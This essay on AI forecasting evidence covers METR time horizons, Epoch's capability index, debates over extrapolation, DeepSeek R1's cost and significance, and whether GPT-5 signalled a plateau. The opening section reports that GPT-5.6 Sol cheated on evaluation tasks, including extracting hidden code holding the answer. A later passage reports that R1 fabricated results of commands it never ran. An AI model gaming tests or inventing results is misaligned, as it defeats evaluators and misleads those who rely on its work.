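METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even its expanded task suite "nearly saturated". Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

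A month later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but considered none of its time-horizon estimates robust. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

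METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. By then, METR was using the trend to help judge a model whose time horizon should have tested the trend. This made a time horizon published in mid-2026 much weaker evidence for forecasters than one published a year earlier.

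METR's next attempt, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

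METR saw the same division earlier in the year. Its *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers March to June, found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

Epoch AI builds its index with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is larger when the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. The expected score is

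σ(a × (C − D))

Epoch estimates all these numbers together to match the expected scores to the reported ones as closely as possible. A model that hasn't been tested on one benchmark still gets a capability estimate from its scores on others. The S-shape also gives more weight to gains near the top of a benchmark, where each extra point is harder to gain. On a single benchmark, going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%.

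METR uses a curve of the same shape, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes people. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' own scores, so it does not need to time people, but its points have no natural unit. GPT-5 scores 150, and nobody can say what a person would have to be able to do to score 170.

### How fast the two trends rise

The doubling time of METR's time horizon depends on which models are included in the fit. In the table, the old tasks are METR's original 170 and the new tasks are its expanded set. 95% intervals are included where METR gives them. The last column shows when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours), starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks.

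| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | One-month horizon, starting from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with older models' original figures | mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | December 2026 |

Later estimates of the doubling time settled at about four months, between the last two rows. Changing the starting year moves the one-month milestone by about 20 months. In the fit that starts in 2023, replacing the old tasks with the new ones cuts the doubling time by a fifth, although most of the models are the same. METR attributes this to the new tasks' slightly different mix of difficulty, which lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent models.

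Progress on Epoch's index sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Among the models that METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). On that conversion, the time horizon would double every four months at 15 points a year and every seven and a half months at 8 points a year.

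These match METR's recent and long-run rates closely. The match is partly to be expected, since the conversion comes from the same models, but the two measures share few tests and both show that progress sped up in 2024. They are less independent as evidence about real work, because most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, like METR's tasks, are self-contained problems that a computer can mark. Both measures could therefore miss the same weakness.

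### The case against extrapolating

Naam's article is the most developed attack on this use of the trends. He thinks METR's chart and Epoch's index may be accurate about benchmarks but are badly misleading about AI research, the work that matters most for short timelines. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed at their own researchers' tasks. From these results, Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend with Epoch's index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

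METR had expected part of this gap. Its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, so a horizon measured in contractor time should be shorter inside a company by about the same factor. This leaves a factor of roughly two to seven, which the messiness of real work could explain. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. METR also found exponential growth in fields outside software, though horizon lengths differed greatly between fields.

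If the gap stays at a factor of 33, it equals five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months if task length doubles every four months. A growing gap would matter much more, because real work would then be on a slower trend. Naam believes the gap is growing. He finds that the length of OpenAI's real tasks at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

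The answer depends heavily on the success rate used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's type fitted to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon that grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling time of five months, but an 80% horizon that grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each month and extrapolates to much shorter tasks, but its 16 minutes matches Naam's figure. Performance on OpenAI's real work almost kept pace with METR's trend at 50% success but barely improved at 80%.

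It is fair to object that the 50% mark is too low, because a company that wants to hand over a job needs a far more reliable worker. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends look very similar on its tasks, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks and let a few broken ones distort the result. However, the 50% horizon has grown from about five times the 80% horizon in the 2025 paper to eight times in early 2026. This widening may come from the curve METR uses, since its analysis found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizon by up to 100%. That explanation does not cover OpenAI's figures, which come from different tasks.

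Another objection is that the trend may depend on rising spending. METR lets a model run up to a generous limit, so a horizon measures what the model can do but not what it costs to run. If developers get longer horizons by using more computing on each task, the gains should slow once an agent costs as much as the person it replaces. Falling prices partly answer this objection, since OpenAI matched its own ARC-AGI-1 result a year later for a small fraction of the cost, but they don't guarantee that next year's performance will be affordable. Progress that depends on rapid growth in total budgets will also slow when that growth stops. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

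Other critics doubt that capability measures are the right evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology". They think it may matter as much as electricity did, but that its effects will take decades to arrive because firms and institutions have to adapt to it. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, takes the same general view and prefers market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. One of his critics had objected that METR's horizons, Epoch's index and RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth.

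The two sides are partly forecasting different things. Market indicators are good evidence of how much AI is worth to the firms that use it today, and slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden economic transformation. Slow adoption is weaker evidence against AGI as a capability, since a system could exist for years before most firms reorganised around it. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Hanania's side has its best argument where adoption is slow because the models fail at the work, which brings the dispute back to Naam's evidence.

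### From month-long tasks to automated AI research

METR's chart doesn't mark a point at which AI becomes AGI, so a forecaster needs further steps to get from the trend to AGI. Greenblatt set out his in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). They end at the full automation of AI research and development, which many forecasters use as a stand-in for AGI or expect to lead to it quickly.

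| Step | Greenblatt's estimate, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| From GPT-5 to 80% reliability on tasks that take a month | about 4 years, if the horizon doubles every 170 days |
| From there to full automation of research engineering | about 2 years, and probably more than 1 |
| From there to full automation of AI research and development | roughly 3 months to 1.5 years |

Research engineering means building and running experiments. Full automation of AI research also includes choosing what to try, which takes something close to the judgement that models lacked on METR's newest tasks. Adding the three typical gaps together puts full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. This fits Greenblatt's overall forecast, which gave a 45% chance of full automation by the start of 2033, though such a sum is only a rough guide to the middle of a forecast.

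Each step is uncertain by much more than a launch can shift it. The first step is four years, or 8.6 doublings at 170 days each, so an error of 30 days in the doubling time would move it by eight and a half months. GPT-5's shortfall moved it by about one month. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up by themselves. The argument for a speed-up is that a system with the skills for a project of several months already has most of what it needs for one of several years, so each further doubling should take less time. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that this would make doublings twice as fast, on average, before the one-month mark, and Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%. If that happened, the first step would take two years instead of four.

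Greenblatt expects time horizons to mean little beyond one month, so the chart cannot help with the second step. His two-year figure is his judgement of the gap between succeeding at tidy benchmark tasks and doing a research engineer's whole job. Success varies widely across that job. In OpenAI's November figures, its agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them, and 25% when they wrote the code that serves models to users.

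Measurements since then have shortened the first step. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a month. Those doublings would take until late 2028 at Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days, or until early 2028 at a doubling time of four months. Greenblatt's estimate had pointed to August 2029. The change of ten months or more came from several models over half a year, and the other two steps remain as uncertain as before.

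One piece of evidence from November 2026 does bear on the later steps. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts their range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August 2025, Greenblatt guessed that automation might start to speed up research substantially at the one-month mark. If METR is right, the substantial speed-up has come while the 80% horizon is still measured in hours, and all three steps should take less time than he thought.

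Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and one sceptic of rapid acceleration wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among those most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Forecasters can reasonably shorten their timelines because of the finding, but by less than if Anthropic had published the data.

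## What DeepSeek R1 was evidence for

Much of the reaction in January 2025 treated two DeepSeek models as one. DeepSeek released V3, a conventional model trained mainly to predict text, in December 2024. R1, released on 20 January, is V3 with further training in reasoning. The famous "$6 million" price was for V3, but the claim that China had caught up spread after R1's release.

### What the $6 million covered

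DeepSeek set out the arithmetic in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

2.788 million GPU hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

A GPU hour is one hour on one chip, here Nvidia's H800, and $2 is an assumed rental price. About 96% of the hours went to the main training run, in which 2,048 chips processed 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in under two months. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded its earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the reasoning training that turned V3 into R1.

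In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week after R1's release, Amodei compared this figure with the cost of training a single American model, whereas many people had compared it with the billions that American companies spend in total. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than V3 on many tests, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many.

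Nvidia lost $589 billion in one day, about 17% of its value. The fall made sense if cheaper training meant AI companies would buy fewer chips. Amodei called it "baffling", because companies put such savings into training better models. Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, later judged the market's reaction "massively overblown" and perhaps in the wrong direction. He noted that Nvidia rose about 4% when DeepSeek released its next version of R1 in May, but that comparison is weak, because Nvidia published quarterly results in the same week. In either case, the share price reflected investors' views on future chip sales and carried little information about when AGI would arrive.

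### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei argued that V3's training cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third to a quarter as much as Sonnet had. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet and estimated that doubling its training budget would close the gap, which he thought was generous to DeepSeek. It would then have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money.

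The eightfold figure is at the high end of what his assumptions support. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over seven to ten months, and allowing for V3's lower quality doubles that to between 4.5 and 6.3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, which is one reading of "a few $10M's", V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is on trend. The table shows how the conclusion changes with his two main assumptions.

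| Assumptions | Expected saving | V3's actual saving of 5.4 times |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall 4x a year, and V3 is worth half of Sonnet's budget | 4.5 to 6.3 times | On trend |
| Costs fall 4x a year, and V3 is as good as Sonnet | 2.2 to 3.2 times | Five to eight months early |
| Costs fall 1.68x a year, and V3 is worth half of Sonnet's budget | 2.7 to 3.1 times | A year or more early |

The rate of 1.68 comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, which counted only better algorithms. He thought progress had since sped up, and better chips and more efficient use of them raise the rate further. As support, he noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, was a better model and cost users about a tenth as much. That is a faster fall than fourfold a year, but prices can fall for reasons other than cheaper training.

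Amodei also had a stake in the answer. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he was arguing for tighter export controls. That argument would have been weaker if V3 had shown that a company short of chips could overtake the Americans. He withheld Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders cannot check the most important number. But he did concede that this was the first time a Chinese company had led in demonstrating an expected fall in cost, and he considered that geopolitically significant.

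The essay annoyed many Chinese engineers. Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter, published a widely shared rebuttal by one of them, whom it did not name, in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. He agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek had not surpassed OpenAI or Anthropic and that its success was the predictable result of economic forces. He wrote that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have done the same by following a known path, and DeepSeek happened to get there first. But he disagreed about policy, arguing that restrictions can delay Chinese companies but cannot keep them out for long, because AI research spreads through published papers and shared code.

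Amodei and the engineer had opposite aims, but they agreed that V3 did not break the cost trend. Their agreement is better evidence than Amodei's word alone, although treating the result as inevitable also suited the engineer's conclusion.

### What was new about R1

The best case that R1 was important news starts with an experimental model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it from the base version of V3, using problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the program rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek did not show the model any human-written solutions during this training.

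During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 differently, adding thousands of example conversations and further rounds of training. The result for training without human examples therefore comes from R1-Zero, not from R1, the model that the public used.

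If models can learn to reason without expert solutions, which are slow and expensive to collect, progress is limited mainly by computing power and the supply of problems with checkable answers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quoted ARC Prize's view that R1-Zero was "significantly more important than R1", and asked whether the big laboratories already knew this or Amodei was playing it down. Amodei had written that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI had used a similar method, the public learned from R1-Zero something about reasoning models that the frontier developers already knew. Outsiders who had suspected that o1 depended on a secret, costly ingredient had reason to expect somewhat faster progress.

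R1 also showed how quickly a rival could copy a new method, which is evidence about who leads and by how much. It came out a little over four months after o1-preview, even though OpenAI had hidden its model's reasoning from users. On WeirdML, a set of hard programming problems, an open model had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model there, though it did not catch up with the closed ones.

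However, R1 was probably not a good guide to how easily later models could be copied. Amodei thought reinforcement learning was at an early stage, when raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could temporarily make good reasoning models. Mowshowitz likewise thought DeepSeek had benefited from a moment when this training was still cheap, and that its shortage of computing power would hurt it more as the cost rose.

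Letting anyone download R1 affected how widely the technology spread. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek models grew nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which is part of the standards agency NIST. This large increase in adoption required no advance at the frontier.

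### Whether China had caught up

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) put R1's time horizon at about 35 minutes, based on 76 tasks. This was slightly better than o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR concluded that the best open models matched the frontier models of seven months earlier, while costing 5 to 28 times less to run. The gap between release dates was smaller, as R1 came out only four months after o1-preview.

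A month earlier, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) had reported a result of about 30 minutes for V3, level with the frontier of six months before. METR added that open models had previously lagged much further behind. It also checked whether V3 had memorised the answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. V3 did about as well when METR reworded the questions, and better on 18 unpublished ones. So people were right that the gap had narrowed, and DeepSeek's GPQA scores were real.

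Reasoning training raised the time horizon on METR's tasks surprisingly little, from about 33 minutes for V3 to 35 for R1, or less than a tenth of a doubling. DeepSeek, by contrast, had reported gains of 30 and 38 percentage points on two tests of competitive programming. R1 was good at solving a well-defined problem in one attempt, but on longer jobs it made up the results of commands it had never run and struggled to fix its own mistakes. METR spent less than a week adapting its software to R1 and speculated that basic training for longer jobs could improve the model significantly, so its estimate may be too low.

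People also made the comparison in the week most favorable to DeepSeek, because the gap between a leader and a follower is narrowest just after the follower's release. OpenAI had shown o3's results in December, and it released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January, 11 days after R1. Mowshowitz thought it was very clear within two weeks that American companies were still ahead. He also argued that DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could, with little safety testing, which made it look less far behind than it was.

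If China had caught up, DeepSeek's next models should have stayed level with the frontier. METR tested them in June 2025 and, according to a summary relayed by PulseAugur, found the mid-2025 versions similar to frontier models from late 2024. CAISI's tests that autumn show where DeepSeek's models fell short. The scores in the table are percentages from CAISI's later report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

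| Test | R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Cybersecurity challenges (Cybench) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

R1 nearly matched GPT-5 on general knowledge but was far behind it on software and cybersecurity tasks, which require a model to work through many steps. Since GPT-5 is seven months newer than R1, the fair comparison is with V3.1, which was much closer to GPT-5 on software but still far behind on cybersecurity. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, summarised the results as "American AI dominates", and his department, which oversees CAISI, had an obvious interest in that conclusion. However, METR,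 which is independent of the government, had found the same weakness in longer tasks.

CAISI found that by September 2025, one American model did similar work for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model. This fits Amodei's prediction that American companies would soon match DeepSeek's savings.

### How the gap looked in 2026

Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* claims instead that the overall lead has changed hands more than once since early 2025. Both sources are compatible with a strong Chinese position, though Gradient Flow also finds a large American advantage in coding agents that shows no sign of closing.

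In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models from any country had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. An earlier Epoch estimate was three months and 7 points. The four-month and 8-point figures don't quite agree, because 8 points is about six months of progress at the frontier's recent average pace.

How far DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, trailed American models depends on the tests used. Artificial Analysis (2026), whose index combines several benchmarks, gave it 52 points, up from 42 for V3.2. It ranked second among open reasoning models, behind Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A week later, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models only 6 points behind the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 roughly matched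 American models that were two months old.

CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months and judged V4 similar to GPT-5. It chose its tests, some of which were not public, before seeing any results. V4 scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but on a private test of translating programs between coding languages it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. On CAISI's combined scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, so its odds were about 12 times as high.

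V4 was also cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs, so DeepSeek had regained a cost advantage. V4 had a quieter reception than R1. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, covered it as one of several major open releases that month.

Government testers disagree about which way the gap is moving. CAISI's results show it widening, while the UK's AI Security Institute, as reported by NDTV, found that V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind. The institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. None of these estimates is zero, and most fall between four and eight months, so in January 2025 it was defensible to say "nearly caught up" but not "caught up".

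People have been slow to agree on what DeepSeek R1 showed. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and its model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. scaling01 (2026) observed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the argument about how far China was behind then started again.

### Whether R1 should have moved AGI dates

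R1 could have brought AGI closer by making progress cheaper, by adding competitors, or by making the existing ones race.

Cheaper training speeds up the frontier if companies spend the savings on better models, as Amodei expects. Suppose V3's techniques made training twice as efficient, no American laboratory had them, and all of them adopted the techniques at once. If training costs fall fourfold each year, that equals six months of efficiency gains. But spending on training is also growing, and if it tripled every year, the frontier would make the same progress in about three months without the techniques. Under these invented numbers, three months is therefore a generous upper limit on how much sooner AGI would arrive. A forecaster who thought there was a one-in-four chance that the techniques were new to American companies should have expected AGI about three weeks sooner.

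More competitors bring AGI closer only if they can push the frontier forward. R1 was behind the frontier, and the companies most likely to copy DeepSeek have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open publication could still help everyone if it lets researchers at many institutions improve a method that only a few companies had understood. R1-Zero is the most likely example, though its effect on the frontier is hard to separate from what the leading companies were already doing.

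Racing is the route with the least certain effect, and a forecaster had little reason to be confident even about its direction. If American companies and officials believed that China was close behind, they might spend more or test less, and AGI would come sooner even if the belief was wrong. But Amodei's account implies that companies were already spending as much as they could afford on training. The stock market's first response also suggested that AGI could come later, since investors who expect less demand for chips are less willing to pay for data centres.

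AI progress sped up in 2024, before R1 was released, which is another reason not to update much on R1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models at the leading companies. Forecasters who wanted to update on reasoning models had better evidence in o1 and o3. METR found that reasoning training barely lengthened R1's time horizon, which was, if anything, a small reason for caution.

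Amodei kept his forecast of 2026 or 2027 and wrote that DeepSeek's releases "don't change this" because he had always included falling costs in the forecast. The Metaculus median moved later during 2025, so if R1 moved it earlier at first, the effect did not last.

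## Whether GPT-5 showed a plateau

Unlike R1, GPT-5 raised doubts about whether the frontier was still moving at all. *New Scientist* reported that the model's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", *The New Yorker* asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked "Is AI hitting a wall?" Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collected these headlines and objected that the *Financial Times* had cut short a quotation from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy. The newspaper quoted him as saying it made sense for people to focus on applications over abstract ideas like AGI, but left out his next point, that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". It updated the article only after he complained in public.

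Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, argued the sceptical side in *The New York Times*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* partly in reply. He compared such claims to declaring in 1911 that a 1906 warning of great-power war had been refuted because no war had come.

The sceptics' claims differ in strength. Progress can slow without stopping, and even a year without progress need not mean AGI is far off. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, made the strongest claim when he called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

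Many of these verdicts depend on the premise that GPT-5 tested what happens when a developer makes a model much larger. OpenAI had trained each earlier whole-numbered GPT with roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken 10^27 arithmetic operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If OpenAI had used that much computing and gained little, the sceptics would have had strong evidence that making models larger no longer improves them much.

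### How GPT-5 scored in August 2025

Just after the launch, Wildeford compared GPT-5 with its rivals on the main public tests.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5's position |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Length of software tasks | New record, 2 hours 17 minutes |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | An advance, in line with the trend |
| LMArena | Users' blind votes between two answers | Narrowly first, ahead of Google's Gemini |
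| Deep Research Bench | Research and analysis | First, but within the margin of error |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Level with Gemini and xAI's Grok |
| SWE-bench Verified, as run by Epoch AI | Repairs to real software | Behind Claude Opus 4.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No better than Grok 4 |

Wildeford had forecast a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The measured figure was about a third of a doubling below his central estimate and well inside the interval. He gave little weight to the LMArena result because he thought its voters could no longer tell a good model from a great one.

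GPT-5's failure to lead everywhere is mostly evidence about OpenAI's competitors. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier, and xAI had released Grok 4 the month before. A plateau would show up as a flat best score across all developers over many months. One company can lose its lead while that score keeps rising. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-5 fell in the middle of the faster trend that Epoch's index had followed since April 2024. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) noted that AI systems' ability to work on their own might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

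### GPT-5 against GPT-4 and against o3

The *New Scientist* article argued that on many benchmarks GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked for examples, the article's writer, Alex Wilkins, named two. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%.

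GPT-5 could not have gained much more on either test. On HumanEval, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%, a gain of 26 points out of a possible 33. On the S-shaped scale that Epoch uses for its index, that gain is equivalent to going from 50% to 87%.

The difference is much larger on harder tests. GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro. The mathematics comparison is less fair because GPT-5 Pro is the most expensive version of the model and the score is OpenAI's own. Over the same period, the price of processing a million tokens fell from $37.50 to $3.44.

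The time horizon was nine seconds for GPT-3, about five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It doubled every 6.7 months over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.1 months over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Obsolete calculates gains of 3,230% and 2,640% and interprets the smaller second figure as a relative slowdown, but these percentages don't account for the shorter time between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

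METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raises the estimate for GPT-5 and lowers the one for the original GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes, so GPT-5's horizon becomes 61 times as long as GPT-4's instead of 26 times. That implies the horizon doubled about every five months. Like any trend that starts at GPT-4, this probably overstates the growth in ability.

A comparison with GPT-4 cannot refute the plateau claim, however. If progress had stopped in April 2025, GPT-5 would still have looked far better than a model from March 2023. The comparison measures how much AI improved over more than two years, and it does rule out the idea that the whole period since GPT-4 was disappointing.

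Measurements of GPT-5 and o3 fit continued progress better than a stall, although the models launched less than four months apart, which is too short a time to establish a rate. Over that period, the record time horizon of an OpenAI model rose by 47% on METR's old tasks and by 77% on its new ones. GPT-5 also appears to have been more efficient. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads OpenAI's charts as showing that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench and GPQA, an improvement that top scores alone would not show.

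### Why GPT-5 was a weak test of scaling

OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it released earlier in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before it. Epoch's comparison is an estimate, because OpenAI does not publish the figures, and it covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks the total computing for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

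Epoch's explanation starts with post-training, the training a model receives after it learns to predict text. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the reasoning methods of late 2024, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and took a small fraction of the additional compute.

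In Epoch's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 gets $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training spending could match its performance. Epoch calls this tenfold saving on pretraining a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would presumably have produced a better model than GPT-5, but Epoch argues that OpenAI did not have time. Post-training a large model needs more experiments, more computing for each experiment and more high-quality training problems than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting GPT-5 since November 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

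Altman's own explanation, a shortage of chips, put more weight on the cost of running models. Epoch accepts this cost as a possible reason but is unsure how much it mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller one to imitate it.

OpenAI's choice shows that pretraining offered worse returns per dollar than the alternative in 2025, but not that the returns had vanished. A sceptic could argue that OpenAI would have built a bigger model if it had expected large returns from one. But Wildeford doubted that it could have trained a model with ten times the computing used for GPT-4.5 by August, because the first phase of Stargate, its data-centre project, would not be finished until the end of the year.

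GPT-4.5 was a much better test than GPT-5. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, estimated how well such a model should perform using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Those models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the differences between them come mostly from scale. GPT-4.5 met or beat the trend they set.

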